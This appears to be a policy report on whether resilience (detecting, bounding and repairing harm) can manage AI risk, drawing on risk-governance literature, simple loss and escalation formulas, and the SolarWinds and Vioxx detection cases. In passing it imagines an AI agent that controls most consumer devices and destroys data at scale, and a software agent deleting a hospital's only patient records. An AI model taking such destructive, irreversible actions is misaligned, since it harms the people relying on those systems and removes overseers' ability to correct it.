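# When resilience can manage AI risk: noticing, bounding and undoing harm

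## What does a resilience strategy for AI risk assume?

A resilience strategy for AI risk relies more on preparing society to withstand, limit and recover from harm than on restricting who may hold a capability. Other fields have long worked this way. An electricity company cannot stop a storm, but it can strengthen its lines so that fewer homes lose power and keep crews on call to restore it sooner.

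The rival strategy, nonproliferation, aims to limit the number of actors who can obtain powerful AI capabilities. Export controls on AI chips are one way to do this. Governments could also require licences to build or distribute powerful models, or ban open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A government can pursue both resilience and nonproliferation, but they conflict over openness because a freely available model helps both defenders and attackers.

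Advocates of resilience accept that some harms will happen and that people will suffer them before anyone puts them right, whereas nonproliferation tries to prevent such harms. Accepting this is reasonable for some harms but terrible for others, so the case for resilience depends largely on which kind AI produces.

### The normal-technology thesis

In April 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They use "normal" to describe a technology that, like electricity or the internet, can transform a society and that people can still control without drastic intervention.

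Narayanan and Kapoor start from the gap between what a model can do and what people do with it. Laboratories may invent new methods quickly, but someone must then turn the methods into products, and organisations must change their habits, staffing and rules to use the products well. Nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, electricity had done little to raise productivity figures because factory owners had yet to redesign their buildings around it. For AI, they cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of US adults used generative AI, but that use came to only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. One of their examples is a tool from the health-software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases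 in hospitals. Its developers had let it base predictions on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is information that would come too late for a useful prediction.

They conclude that if harm arises mostly when people deploy a system, and deployment is slow, then companies, regulators and users get many chances to intervene between a laboratory advance and its effects. An organisation tries a system on minor work before trusting it with anything important, and a system that misreads its instructions should fail on the minor work. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), their restatement of the thesis, calls this long causal chain its core and treats particular forecasts as secondary.

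The forecast of slow spread still matters because it gives people time to notice and correct mistakes. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) describes AI as rapidly becoming integral to the core functioning of US critical infrastructure, with adoption outrunning the ability to guard against the risks. That does not refute the forecast outright, since a grid operator may use AI to predict demand long before letting it operate switches, but it does mean that nobody should assume there will be enough time to correct mistakes. Narayanan himself, in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), defends the framework unless some discontinuity arrives, for instance through AI that improves itself. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) nonetheless takes a firmer policy position, calling resilience the most neglected defence against AI risk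 and arguing that it should become central.

### Four ways to govern a new technology

Narayanan and Kapoor borrow their classification of the options from two legal scholars. In *Resilience*, Marchant and Stevens (2017) sort approaches to governing new technologies by whether they act before or after harm, and whether they lean toward permitting the technology or restricting it.

| Approach | Acts | Leaning | Example given by Marchant and Stevens |
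|---|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis | Before harm | Permissive | A new chemical |
| Precaution | Before harm | Prohibitive | Genetic modification of a flu virus |
| Liability | After harm | Prohibitive | A self-driving car accident |
| Resilience | After harm | Permissive | Artificial intelligence |

Risk analysts estimate how likely and how severe a harm is, then reduce it to an acceptable level. This works for a new chemical, which laboratories can test on cells and animals, but much less well for poorly understood technologies, because the estimates then depend mostly on assumptions. For dioxins and furans, two families of toxic compounds, estimates from the same experiments can differ 1,600-fold. Under precaution, regulators hold a technology back until its makers show that it is safe, and society forgoes the benefits in the meantime. Liability makes whoever caused an injury pay for it.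 But a worker whose lungs were damaged by carbon nanotubes may be unable to prove whose nanotubes did the damage, and by then the manufacturer may no longer exist.

Resilience lets a technology go ahead while people watch for trouble and stand ready to respond. Marchant and Stevens take this form of trial and error from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. They recommend mixing all four approaches, weighted according to the stakes. Writing five years before ChatGPT, they put AI under resilience because they judged the danger from superintelligence "diffuse and distant" and too slight to justify giving up the benefits.

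They treat modifying the H5N1 flu virus as a case for precaution because an escape could be catastrophic and irreversible, and they say more generally that serious, irreversible risks strengthen the case for acting in advance. An AI system that helps someone modify a virus fits both their AI example and their flu example. By their own reasoning, the irreversible outcome would favor precaution.

### What the strategy includes

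"Resilience" has no settled meaning. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) note in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* that researchers use it for an attribute, a process and an outcome. Marchant and Stevens treat resilience as something that limits harm and speeds recovery only after something has gone wrong, though people must prepare the tools beforehand.

Narayanan and Kapoor define resilience more broadly, as reducing both the severity of harm when it occurs and the chance that a shock causes harm at all. A shock is an event that may or may not lead to harm, such as the theft of a company's model or a sudden jump in what attackers can do. If thieves steal a model that is good at finding software flaws, but hospitals have already repaired those flaws, no patient suffers. Critics who equate resilience with cleaning up afterwards therefore overlook the part of the proposal that prevents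 harm.

They sort the measures into four groups:

- Some strengthen society in general, such as protecting the free press and equitable labour markets.
- Others build the capacity on which good defences and good policy depend. Examples are technical expertise in government and transparency rules for developers of high-stakes AI.
- A further group gives direct protection however AI develops, for instance early warning systems and mandatory reporting of adverse events.
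- The last group promotes competition and spreads control, for example through open model releases. These measures help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to contain.

They hope that people with very different views of AI can agree on the first three groups of measures, though they think experts are unlikely to agree about the risks. They recommend pursuing the last group cautiously and being ready to change course.

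Narayanan and Kapoor reject nonproliferation more firmly. They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and that falling costs will make restrictions ever harder to enforce. They also think restriction leaves society brittle. If a few companies supply everyone, one flaw in one model exposes every product that relies on it, and a policy that depends on keeping a model secret offers little protection once the model leaks. They prefer downstream defences, which are safeguards placed where an attack would do its damage. For example, email filters and browser warnings stop a fraudulent message whether a person or an AI wrote it.

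Nobody can yet say how much resilience is enough. Gandhi and colleagues propose measuring a country's vulnerability, its capacity to cope immediately after a shock, and its capacity to adapt over the longer term. For a biological attack, stockpiles of medicines would count toward coping, and screening orders for synthetic DNA would count toward adapting. They tried the method on Australia and found gaps worth closing, but without an agreed baseline they could not tell whether the country's overall performance was adequate.

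### Avoiding, defending and remedying

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), published a year before *AI as Normal Technology*, describes in more detail where society can intervene. It sets out a chain of five stages: someone develops an AI capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and the harm leads to a wider impact. Limits on AI models act on the first two stages. The paper uses "adaptation" to mean measures that take those two stages as given and act on the other three.

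Their running example is a criminal who uses AI to write emails that trick particular employees of an arms manufacturer into giving up access to its files. Avoidance makes the attempt harder or more expensive, for example by keeping staff names and contact details out of easy reach. Defence is meant to make the emails fail once they arrive, through staff training, automatic warnings and tight limits on who can open sensitive files. Remedy reduces the harm after the thief gets in. If the company has planted false documents among the real ones, a foreign government that buys the stolen files learns less from them. The same scheme covers harms to public institutions. If an election is proven to have been manipulated, the remedy may be to hold it again, as Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have done after flawed votes.

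Society has to keep doing this as AI changes, so Bernardi and colleagues add a cycle of three steps: identify and assess the risks, identify and assess possible responses, then carry out the chosen responses and measure whether they work. They define resilience as society's capacity to run this cycle. They acknowledge that the cycle can stall. Governments took decades to act on smoking after its danger was widely understood, and AI often causes harm far less directly than smoking causes disease.

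Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to limits on AI capabilities, and they say they worry that readers will take it as a reason to relax those limits. It is therefore possible to accept the case for resilience without rejecting nonproliferation.

### Three conditions

These arguments for resilience rely on three conditions, though none of the authors lists them. People must notice the harm, it must stay within bounds, and someone must be able to repair it. The conditions apply to whatever gets past avoidance and defence. Blocking a harmful email leaves nothing to repair, though people usually learned to block such emails from earlier ones that got through.

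This report uses *legibility* to mean the degree to which people can notice a harm, recognise it as harm and trace it to its cause while action is still useful. Narayanan and Kapoor use the word only for AI systems whose activity human overseers can follow, but the broader idea appears in all three texts. A regulator cannot recall a product that nobody suspects, and the cycle of adaptation begins with identifying a risk. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast vehicle crashes with the harms of social media. When a vehicle crashes, investigators can usually connect the injury to a fault, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still dispute which social ills social media's recommendation algorithms cause, and regulators have been slow to act.

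*Boundedness* means that a harm stays small enough for society to survive and repair. Marchant and Stevens quote a definition of resilience in which a system goes through a shock while keeping essentially the same function and structure. This assumes that the system survives, with courts, engineers and money still available. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that one company might grow so large that its failure "might take down civilization with it", and they imagine a single AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and destroys data on a catastrophic scale. They propose preventing such concentration, so boundedness in their scheme depends partly on policy and can fail if the policy does.

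*Recoverability* is how fully, how soon and at what cost people can restore the functions, rights or options lost to a harm. Marchant and Stevens's exception for irreversible risks depends on recoverability. Bernardi and colleagues similarly warn that some harms could do permanent damage if they run unchecked even briefly. Their example is mass unemployment that leads to political instability, which would be harder to put right than the early stages of automation.

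### An ordinary case

Suppose a state agency's software for reviewing disability benefits wrongly ends payments to 4,000 people because it treats a missing form as a refusal to cooperate. Claimants complain within weeks. A legal-aid office sees the pattern, and the agency confirms the fault. Officials switch the software off, return to manual review, restore the payments and compensate the claimants. This is resilience working as its advocates intend, and it depends on a fair amount of luck and preparation.

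People complained quickly because the loss was obvious. Their payments did not arrive on the due date, and a letter named the agency that had stopped them. The legal-aid office saw enough cases to suspect a common cause, and the agency had recorded which decisions the software made. Without those records, the 4,000 cases might have looked like unrelated clerical errors.

Withdrawal needed an official with the power to order it and staff who still knew how to review a claim by hand. Neither is guaranteed. Marchant and Stevens recall that the US Food and Drug Administration once had weak powers over drugs and medical devices already on sale, and usually had to publicise a danger and hope that the manufacturer would withdraw the product.

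The damage stayed bounded because only one programme in one state used the software, and because the missed payments were discovered within a cycle or two. If every state had bought the same product, the same fault would have appeared everywhere at once, and there might have been too few caseworkers to go back to manual review.

Compensation depended on records of what each person was owed, legal authority to pay it and money. For the most dangerous technologies, Marchant and Stevens suggest securing the money in advance by making developers buy insurance, post a bond or pay into a fund. Even then, payment does not undo all the harm. A claimant who lost a home in the second month gets the arrears but perhaps not the home, and one who went without medicine may never regain full health. The benefits system recovered completely, but a strategy that measures only the system's recovery will overlook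 these claimants.

None of this would have started if the software had instead cut every award by three per cent. Payments would still have arrived on time, and few claimants would have known the correct figure. The agency would probably have found the error only if it had decided, before anyone complained, to recalculate a sample of awards by hand.

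## Why does learning from error need harms that can be seen and undone?

The case for resilience depends on learning from mistakes, and an agency cannot learn from an error that nobody has found. The best-known arguments for resilience date from the 1970s and 1980s, when people were debating nuclear power and industrial chemicals.

### Trial and error

Wildavsky (1979), in *Trial Without Error*, defended risk-taking only days after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. He wrote to the journal *American Scientist* about his article "No Risk Is the Highest Risk of All", which the accident seemed to refute. He replied that requiring a guarantee against error before any trial would forbid everything new, because nobody knows in advance how a new thing will turn out. The steam engine would have failed such a test. First models are rarely reliable, and later users get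 safer machines because earlier users ran into the faults. He thought the same held outside engineering. Scientists advance by rejecting theories that fail, and he considered the power to throw out bad officials the essence of democracy.

Wildavsky turned this into a general theory in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He calls prevention "anticipation", and the book's chapter *Anticipation Versus Resilience* describes it as control "by a central mind" that tries to predict dangers and stop them before they do damage. Forbidding the sale of a drug is an example. His example of resilience is an industry that can invent new drugs when new diseases appear. Anticipation fails if the planners guard against the wrong danger, because they have then used up money and effort that people need when the real one arrives. Resilience depends on resources that are useful for almost any problem. *Risk and Safety*,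 by Wildavsky and Wildavsky, lists wealth, knowledge, energy, communication and organisational capacity.

Wildavsky's theory includes a "rule of sacrifice", under which a whole system stays stable only if its parts take risks and sometimes fail. He therefore opposed state rescues of large failing firms. He mentions in passing that backups protect a system only while one part can fail without its backups failing too. Short (1990), reviewing the book in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, considers this condition critical, because in large and tightly connected systems a failure in one place tends to cause others. Organisations that all rely on one AI model are exposed in the same way, and if they are all harmed at once, none can learn from another's experience.

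Short also objects that Wildavsky adds up benefits and harms across society and says little about who gets which, so his theory offers little comfort to people who suffer from other people's errors. Short doubts the claim that society has grown safer because new technologies bring more safety than danger. Many "new" hazards were old ones that scientists had only just discovered, and some of the improvement in health came from public monitoring that governments set up in advance. This matters for resilience because somebody has to fund monitoring before anyone knows what it will find.

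### When Wildavsky preferred prevention

Wildavsky held that resilience is worse than prevention only when people know what will happen, when, how and how much, and can act on that knowledge. According to Short, both the danger and the right response must be well understood. If only one is, Wildavsky still leans toward resilience, because prevention based on incomplete knowledge may do more harm than good.

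This test depends on what people know about a danger and leaves out whether they could recover from it. A poorly understood danger fails the test even if it would be fatal, so by default society would wait for it to appear and then try to cope, which is a bad approach if coping is impossible.

Elsewhere Wildavsky did take the size of the harm into account. In a 1979 letter he recommended guarding against the likeliest or most dangerous evils and countering the rest as they occur, and he warned that leaving everything to resilience would overload the capacity to respond. He wrote that he would want to limit nuclear power if it looked likely to dominate the energy industry, since a country with several sources of energy can manage when one goes wrong. *The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978) goes further, arguing that if the slightest error could spread through a system and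 cause catastrophe, people need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. Wildavsky and Weiner also worry that because people can imagine unlimited disasters but have met only a limited number, a society could exhaust itself preparing for ones that never come. Wildavsky thus accepted an exception for unrecoverable harm but doubted that anyone could say reliably which harms qualify.

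### Decisions that are cheap to correct

The British historian of science David Collingridge described a similar problem for regulators. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) he argued that people can avoid a technology's bad effects only if they know about those effects and are able to change the technology. Early on, change is easy but nobody knows what to change. Later the effects are plain, but change has become slow and expensive. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 a different design would have been easy to adopt, but nobody could foresee smog or the trouble with leaded petrol. By the time these were obvious, so many other things depended on the car that changing it meant changing them as well.

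Collingridge thought trying to improve forecasting was hopeless, so he looked for ways to make late correction easier. He called a decision highly *corrigible* if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake costs little, and they can remove those costs quickly and cheaply. These requirements correspond closely to legibility, boundedness and recoverability. He said the cost of a mistake depends on the cost of monitoring, the cost of the error when it occurs, and the time needed to correct it.

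Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that later writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with Collingridge's remedies. Besides corrigibility, he recommended keeping several technical options available and choosing technologies that still perform tolerably when people make mistakes. He also had reservations about large scale, because a system of many small units is easier to change than one built around a few very large plants with specialised infrastructure.

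Controlling new technologies has gone better since 1980 than the dilemma would suggest. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on environmental and safety regulation, points out that a new machine often does harm in a familiar way. Regulators can predict much about the exhaust of an engine they have never seen because they already understand the chemistry. Airlines and nuclear operators face rarer and more complicated failures, but they are relatively few, build in layers of backup, and keep careful track of minor failures. According to the article, trouble is more likely where the cause of harm is newly identified, where the risk depends on how people respond to the technology, or where the capability is diffuse and hard to define. General-purpose AI looks more like these difficult cases than like a new engine. Even the successes needed some luck. Governments let millions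 of dirty cars onto the roads and cleaned them up afterwards, which works only if the environment does not collapse in the meantime.

### What the power to correct is worth

A simple calculation, which is this report's own illustration, shows how these conditions depend on one another. Suppose a policy turns out to be harmful with probability *p*, and that people notice the harm in time with probability *q*. The loss is *c* if they correct it and *L* if they do not. The expected loss is then

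*p*[*qc* + (1 − *q*)*L*].

If nobody could correct anything, the expected loss would be *pL*. The difference between the two is what the power to correct is worth:

*pL* − *p*[*qc* + (1 − *q*)*L*] = *pq*(*L* − *c*).

The table gives four cases, all with *p* = 0.1.

| Case | *q* | *c* | *L* | Expected loss without correction | Expected loss with correction | Worth of the power to correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
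| Ordinary harm | 0.5 | 50 | 1,000 | 100 | 52.5 | 47.5 |
| Nobody notices in time | 0 | 50 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Noticed, but beyond repair | 0.5 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Far larger harm | 0.5 | 50 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 50,002.5 | 49,997.5 |

Being able to repair damage doesn't help if nobody notices the damage in time. For this one decision, even perfect detection is useless if the damage can't be repaired. The benefit depends on the product of detection and repair, so strength in one can't make up for a complete lack of the other.

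The last case should worry advocates of resilience, because it shows that a capacity to recover can be extremely valuable and still be inadequate. The power to correct is worth about a thousand times as much here as in the ordinary case, but the expected loss that remains after correction has also grown, from 52.5 to just over 50,000. On these averages, the policy is worth adopting only if its benefits exceed that loss.

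The calculation covers only one decision, so it leaves out what people learn for the next one, which is most of what Wildavsky valued. It also holds *c* fixed, although many harms become harder to repair the longer they continue.

Croy's main objection to Collingridge is about cost. Monitoring is worth buying only if it costs less than *pq*(*L* − *c*), and in the early days of a technology nobody knows *p* or *L*. In the ordinary case above, a monitoring system that costs 20 is well worth buying. If *p* is really 0.01, the power to correct is worth only 4.75, and the same system is a waste of money. Croy notes that nobody in 1908 could have worked out what it would cost to monitor air pollution from cars, since neither the foresight nor the instruments existed. The mistakes might also be rare or trivial. And when a problem is urgent, as the search for an AIDS cure was, a less flexible approach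 may be sensible.

Croy also objects to the advice to keep options open. Any decision closes some options and opens others, so people learn little from counting those left open. People want good options, and they can't recognise them without some ability to predict. Collingridge had argued that one can judge flexibility from the system alone, without knowing what it will encounter. Croy answers that people build systems to achieve something, so they have to weigh the drawbacks of flexibility against the mistakes it would prevent.

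Croy is right that Collingridge cannot say how much to spend on corrigibility, but there is still reason to prefer it. If two designs cost the same and do the same job, the one whose faults show sooner and cost less to repair is better at any value of *p* above zero. A rough forecast is also often enough, since a householder can sensibly buy a smoke alarm without knowing where a fire would start. Croy himself ends with the moderate proposal that, when knowledge is scarce, people should develop several alternatives and make sure that some are easy to correct.

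### When there is no second trial

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument against relying on correcting errors after they happen in *Existential Risks* (2002). He defines an existential risk as one that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. He argues that trial and error cannot manage such risks because there would be no opportunity to learn from an error. Human institutions and instincts developed in response to dangers that left survivors, such as wild animals, wars and epidemics. He calls for foresight about existential risks and a willingness to pay for prevention before the danger appears.

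Bostrom's case for relying on prediction is hard to dispute when a harm truly is unrecoverable. But people can disagree about which harms are unrecoverable, and there Wildavsky's point has some force: "If experience is unsafe, only theory is left." Prediction is weakest where people have the least experience, which is where Bostrom asks them to rely on it.

Clark (1980), in *Witches, Floods, and Wonder Drugs*, warns against searching for dangers in a way that can never prove the searcher wrong. European witch-hunters tortured suspects who denied the charge, and no answer could clear them. Clark sees a milder version of the same fault in modern hazard testing. If a chemical looks safe at parts per billion, an investigator can always test again at parts per trillion, and only exhaustion or lack of money stops the search before the chemical is judged dangerous. In Spain, the inquisitor Alonso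 Salazar y Frías reviewed the burnings at Logroño and found no case of actual witchcraft. He banned torture and demanded independent evidence, and the number of trials fell sharply.

This is a good reason to ask for evidence when someone predicts catastrophe, but a poor reason to try a technology and see what happens, because if nobody can predict what it will do, nobody can promise that the first bad mistake will be survivable. Witches were also an easy case for scepticism because the danger did not exist.

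Aviation engineers can learn about rare disasters from common minor failures, so they need not wait for a crash to discover a worn part. This works only to the extent that the minor failures and the disaster share causes. Handling a thousand small software faults teaches an organisation little about a danger with different causes.

### Paying to keep options open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained why even someone who cares only about average outcomes should be extra cautious about an irreversible choice. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, retells their example of a redwood forest that the authorities may either preserve or open to logging. Nobody can bring the forest back once loggers have cut it down. If the authorities are unsure what the forest is worth and expect to know more later, it makes sense for them to give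 something up in order to wait.

Suppose the timber is worth 60, and the standing forest will prove to be worth either 100 or nothing, with equal probability. On today's knowledge, preservation is worth 50, so logging is the better choice. But if a survey next year will settle the forest's value, the authorities can wait, then keep the forest if it is worth 100 and take the timber if it is not, for an average of 80. That is 20 more than they would get by logging now, so they should accept a delay that costs up to 20. This gain is the *option value* of waiting. It disappears if no survey is coming, because the authorities would face the same choice next year with the same knowledge. It would also disappear if they could restore the forest at no cost, because they could log now and change their minds later.

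Sunstein warns that both options in a decision often carry irreversible losses. A government that cuts greenhouse gas emissions may prevent permanent damage to the climate, but it also makes companies spend money they cannot recover on equipment. Fisher himself later wrote that, in the abstract, it is unclear whether uncertainty about climate change is a reason to invest sooner or to wait.

For AI, the result favours whichever choice is easier to reverse. Advocates of resilience tend to assume that this means allowing a product, since a government can restrict it later. That is plausible for a system that a company runs on its own computers and can switch off, but much less plausible for an open-weight model, because nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded. Withholding the model for a while keeps both choices available, but the delay also does permanent harm, for instance to a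 patient who dies before a useful tool arrives.

Wildavsky also differed from Arrow and Fisher on where knowledge comes from. Arrow and Fisher's authorities learn about the forest while it is still standing. Wildavsky thought that people learn about a technology mainly by using it, so waiting may teach them little. He recommended sampling the unknown "in small doses", and a limited trial is often a sensible compromise, but it helps only if the harm appears at a small scale and stays there. A hospital can learn a lot by trying a scheduling tool on one ward, but a laboratory can't test the escape of a contagious virus on one street, because the virus could spread beyond it.

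### Physical, economic and political irreversibility

Sunstein observes that almost every choice is irreversible in some sense, because time runs only one way. A couple who spend July in Greece can never spend that July anywhere else. Losing a wisdom tooth is also permanent, but it doesn't require a special policy. Calling a harm irreversible therefore means little without specifying what people have lost, how much it matters and what it would take to restore it. Reversibility is usually a matter of degree. Owners can often return developed land to something like its former state if they spend enough, and even a lost forest may grow back.

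Some losses are *physically* irreversible, because no amount of money or authority can restore what is gone. Death is the clearest case, and the extinction of a species is another. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, extends the idea to losses for which a remedy exists but is not enough, or for which outsiders can never know whether it is enough. For example, back payments may not make up for the harm to a disability claimant who went without medicine. Sunstein adds that people who mourn a species do not regard it as equivalent to some sum of money, so paying them does not replace it.

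*Economic* irreversibility concerns money and effort that people cannot recover, which economists call sunk costs. An advertising campaign has no resale value, and office equipment sells for much less than it cost. A company that has rebuilt its operations around one AI supplier could in principle change back, but it would lose what it had spent and have to pay again. Collingridge's car is mostly an example of economic irreversibility, because replacing it was always physically possible but became more expensive as more of daily life came to depend on it.

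A harm is *politically* irreversible when people have the means to repair it but those who could order the repair will not or cannot do so. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how this often happens. The benefits of an innovation tend to come early and go to particular people, while the harms come late and fall on everyone. By the time the harms are clear, companies and customers have an interest in continuing, so they resist control. Usually this resistance only delays a remedy, and advocates of pollution controls have often lost once or twice before winning. The problem is far more serious if the harm weakens the courts, elections or agencies needed to remedy it.

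A single harm can involve all three kinds. With car exhaust, governments eventually overcame the industry's resistance, manufacturers paid for cleaner engines, and drivers replaced their old cars. These changes came too late for the people who had already died from breathing the fumes.

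## How early must a growing harm be noticed?

The time people have to notice and correct a harm depends on how fast the harm grows and how closely anyone is watching.

*Detection lag* is the time from the start of a harm to its recognition by someone able to act. *Response lag* runs from that recognition to the point where countermeasures take effect. *Escalation time* is how long the harm takes to grow from its start to a size that nobody can repair. Responding after the fact can work only if

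detection lag + response lag < escalation time.

Even then, the countermeasure has to remove harm faster than the harm grows. If it doesn't, it only postpones the point of no return.

### Counting doublings

Suppose a harm doubles every *d*, people notice it at size *H*, and it becomes unrepairable at size *K*. After a further time *t* its size is *H* × 2^(*t*/*d*). Setting this equal to *K* and solving for *t* gives the time left:

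*d* × log₂(*K*/*H*).

The logarithm is the number of doublings between *H* and *K*. If people notice the damage at 1,000 hijacked accounts and it becomes unrepairable at 1,000,000, about ten doublings remain, because ten doublings multiply a number by 1,024.

| Doubling time | Time left if noticed at 1,000 | Extra time if noticed at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | About 100 seconds | 33 seconds |
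| 5 days | About 50 days | 17 days |
| 1 year | About 10 years | 3.3 years |

Some computer worms double in seconds and some epidemics in days. If there are only 100 seconds to respond, only an automatic response can help. Fifty days is long enough for emergency orders but probably not for a new law. Ten years is long enough for almost any response, although a harm that grows so slowly may never set off an alarm.

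Judging by the last column, better monitoring is unlikely to solve the problem. Noticing the harm at a tenth of the size adds only 3.3 doublings, or a third more time. Slowing the harm so that it doubles every ten days instead of every five would double the time left, from 50 days to 100.

Early notice matters more than the formula suggests when the response has a fixed capacity, as most responses do. A harm that doubles every five days grows by about 15% a day. A team that can repair 500 accounts a day can easily outpace it at 1,000 affected accounts, when about 150 are added each day, but not at 10,000, when the daily increase is about 1,500. The harm outgrows the team's capacity at roughly 3,400 accounts, about nine days after it passes 1,000. The team's deadline is therefore about nine days, rather than the 50 the formula gives.

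Society can also shorten the response lag before any harm begins. Bernardi and colleagues mention that two US research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, funded work to harden infrastructure because they expected AI to get better at finding software flaws. Gandhi and colleagues suggest indicators such as medicine stockpiles and how widely organisations install software patches. These are only rough guides to response lag because they measure what a country has ready, not how quickly the country could use it, so a timed drill would be more informative.

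### Where the formula misleads

The formula doesn't account for the fact that real harms eventually run out of victims. A flaw in software that runs on 200,000 machines can't be used to hijack a million, so the formula would predict a disaster that can't happen, though this error at least encourages caution.

Sudden jumps are more dangerous. Attackers may quietly gain access to thousands of systems, wait for months and then use them all at once. Until then, defenders can't see any growth to calculate a deadline from. Other harms do all their damage in one step. If a software agent deletes a hospital's only copy of its patient records, noticing a second later won't bring them back, though it helps other hospitals protect theirs.

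Usually nobody knows *K* either, but the time left depends on the logarithm of *K*, so even a wide range for *K* gives a fairly narrow range of times. If *K* could be anywhere from 100,000 to 10 million, the time left in the five-day case is between 33 and 66 days, and a prudent planner would work with 33.

Mistakes about *d* matter more because the answer changes in direct proportion to *d*, and early counts are unreliable for estimating it. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) draws on a public database that held 1,200 AI incidents in October 2025. According to the paper, reports can lag events by days to months, and they can rise just because the public is paying more attention. Its proposed model therefore estimates the reporting delay and uses Google search trends to adjust for changes in public attention. The correction for delay can be large. If reports arrive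 30 days late and the harm doubles every five days, the true figure is 64 times the reported one, and a planner who thinks there are 50 days left has only 20.

### Four stages of detection

Detection takes four steps, and any of them can be slow. First, some trace of the harm must reach a person or an instrument (the *signal*). Somebody must then see that the trace means harm (*recognition*) and identify its cause (*attribution*). Finally, somebody with the authority to act must *believe* these findings. Better sensors speed up only the signal, which was not the main problem in two well-documented cases outside AI.

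### SolarWinds: a cause that nobody could find

SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software helps large organisations monitor their computer networks. Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into the company's network, perhaps as early as January 2019, according to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *Cybersecurity* (2022). The intruders practised for months with harmless code and then hid a backdoor in an Orion update (Chesney, *SolarWinds and the Holiday Bear Campaign*, 2021). SolarWinds signed the update as genuine and began sending it out in March 2020. About 18,000 customers downloaded it, including the US Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security.

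The backdoor did nothing for about two weeks after installation, then checked for security software and disguised its messages as Orion's routine reports to SolarWinds. Even so, a sign of it appeared within about three months. *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier* (Schneier, 2023) quotes a *Wired* report that in late May the Justice Department noticed one of its servers, running a trial copy of Orion, contacting an unfamiliar system on the internet. The department called in the security firm Mandiant and asked SolarWinds for help, but SolarWinds' engineers could not find a vulnerability in their code. Contact between the two stopped in July, and a month later the department bought the software.

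Others came just as close. Volexity, another security firm, investigated a break-in at a think tank that summer and deduced that the intruders had come through the think tank's SolarWinds machine, but SecurityWeek reports that Volexity could not fully work out how. On 5 October the security company Palo Alto Networks blocked an attack on its own Orion server, isolated the machine and told SolarWinds. "We thought this was an isolated incident," its research group, Unit 42, wrote afterwards. The security company FireEye detected an intrusion in November and announced on 13 December that the attackers had come in through Orion's updates.

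Recognition was fairly quick, since several organisations knew or suspected that someone had attacked them. Attribution took more than six months from the Justice Department's first suspicion. Each victim was investigating its own break-in, and no one could see the pattern without comparing them. The attackers had made comparison difficult by changing file names and other details for each victim. SolarWinds was probably best placed to see the pattern, as both the Justice Department and Palo Alto Networks had contacted it.

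Once FireEye had found the cause, the response was fast. GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response* (2021) records that the US cybersecurity agency issued an emergency directive the same day. Two days later, Microsoft and its partners seized the internet domain that controlled the backdoor and used it to send the backdoor a shutdown command. The response did not depend on knowing who the attackers were. Even three weeks later, on 5 January, US agencies would say only that they were "likely Russian in origin".

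Shutting down the backdoor did not remove intruders who had already moved on to victims' email and cloud accounts. Some of these intruders could forge their own login credentials. The investigation was harder because agencies shared information slowly and, GAO found, had not all preserved the same evidence.

### Vioxx: a warning that people explained away

Merck sold the painkiller rofecoxib as Vioxx from May 1999 to September 2004, and more than 80 million people took it. In June 2000 the US Food and Drug Administration received the results of a large trial. In it, 0.5% of the patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, against 0.1% of those on naproxen, an older painkiller (Patadia, Schuemie, Coloma and colleagues, 2018, *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*).

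This was a clear signal 13 months after launch, and it went straight to the regulator. But the prevailing explanation was that naproxen had protected patients' hearts. For Vioxx to be harmless, naproxen would have had to prevent about four in every five heart attacks, a very large effect for a painkiller. The label carried a warning from April 2002. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after another trial found more heart attacks and strokes among patients on Vioxx than among those on a placebo. Because a placebo can't protect the heart, the earlier explanation couldn't account for this result. More than four years had passed since the first signal, and almost all of that time was spent working out whether Vioxx was the cause and accepting that it was.

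Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib*, asked whether British doctors' records could have revealed the danger of Vioxx sooner. The usual warning system relies on doctors and patients to report suspected side effects. It misses more than 90% of serious ones and is especially poor at detecting side effects that are also common illnesses, presumably because few doctors suspect a pill when a 74-year-old has a heart attack. The researchers compared each patient's use of Vioxx just before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with the same patient's use in earlier months. This method revealed the link two years after launch, while a more conventional comparison between patients took three years.

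Two years is much better than five, but still 11 months later than the trial results the regulator already had. The records would have been most useful as a check on those results, because their comparison didn't depend on naproxen. The early result is also less reliable than it looks. At two years the estimated risk was almost four times normal, compared with less than twice normal over the whole period. Moslemzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that their method exaggerates risk while a drug's use is rising, which is likely soon after launch.

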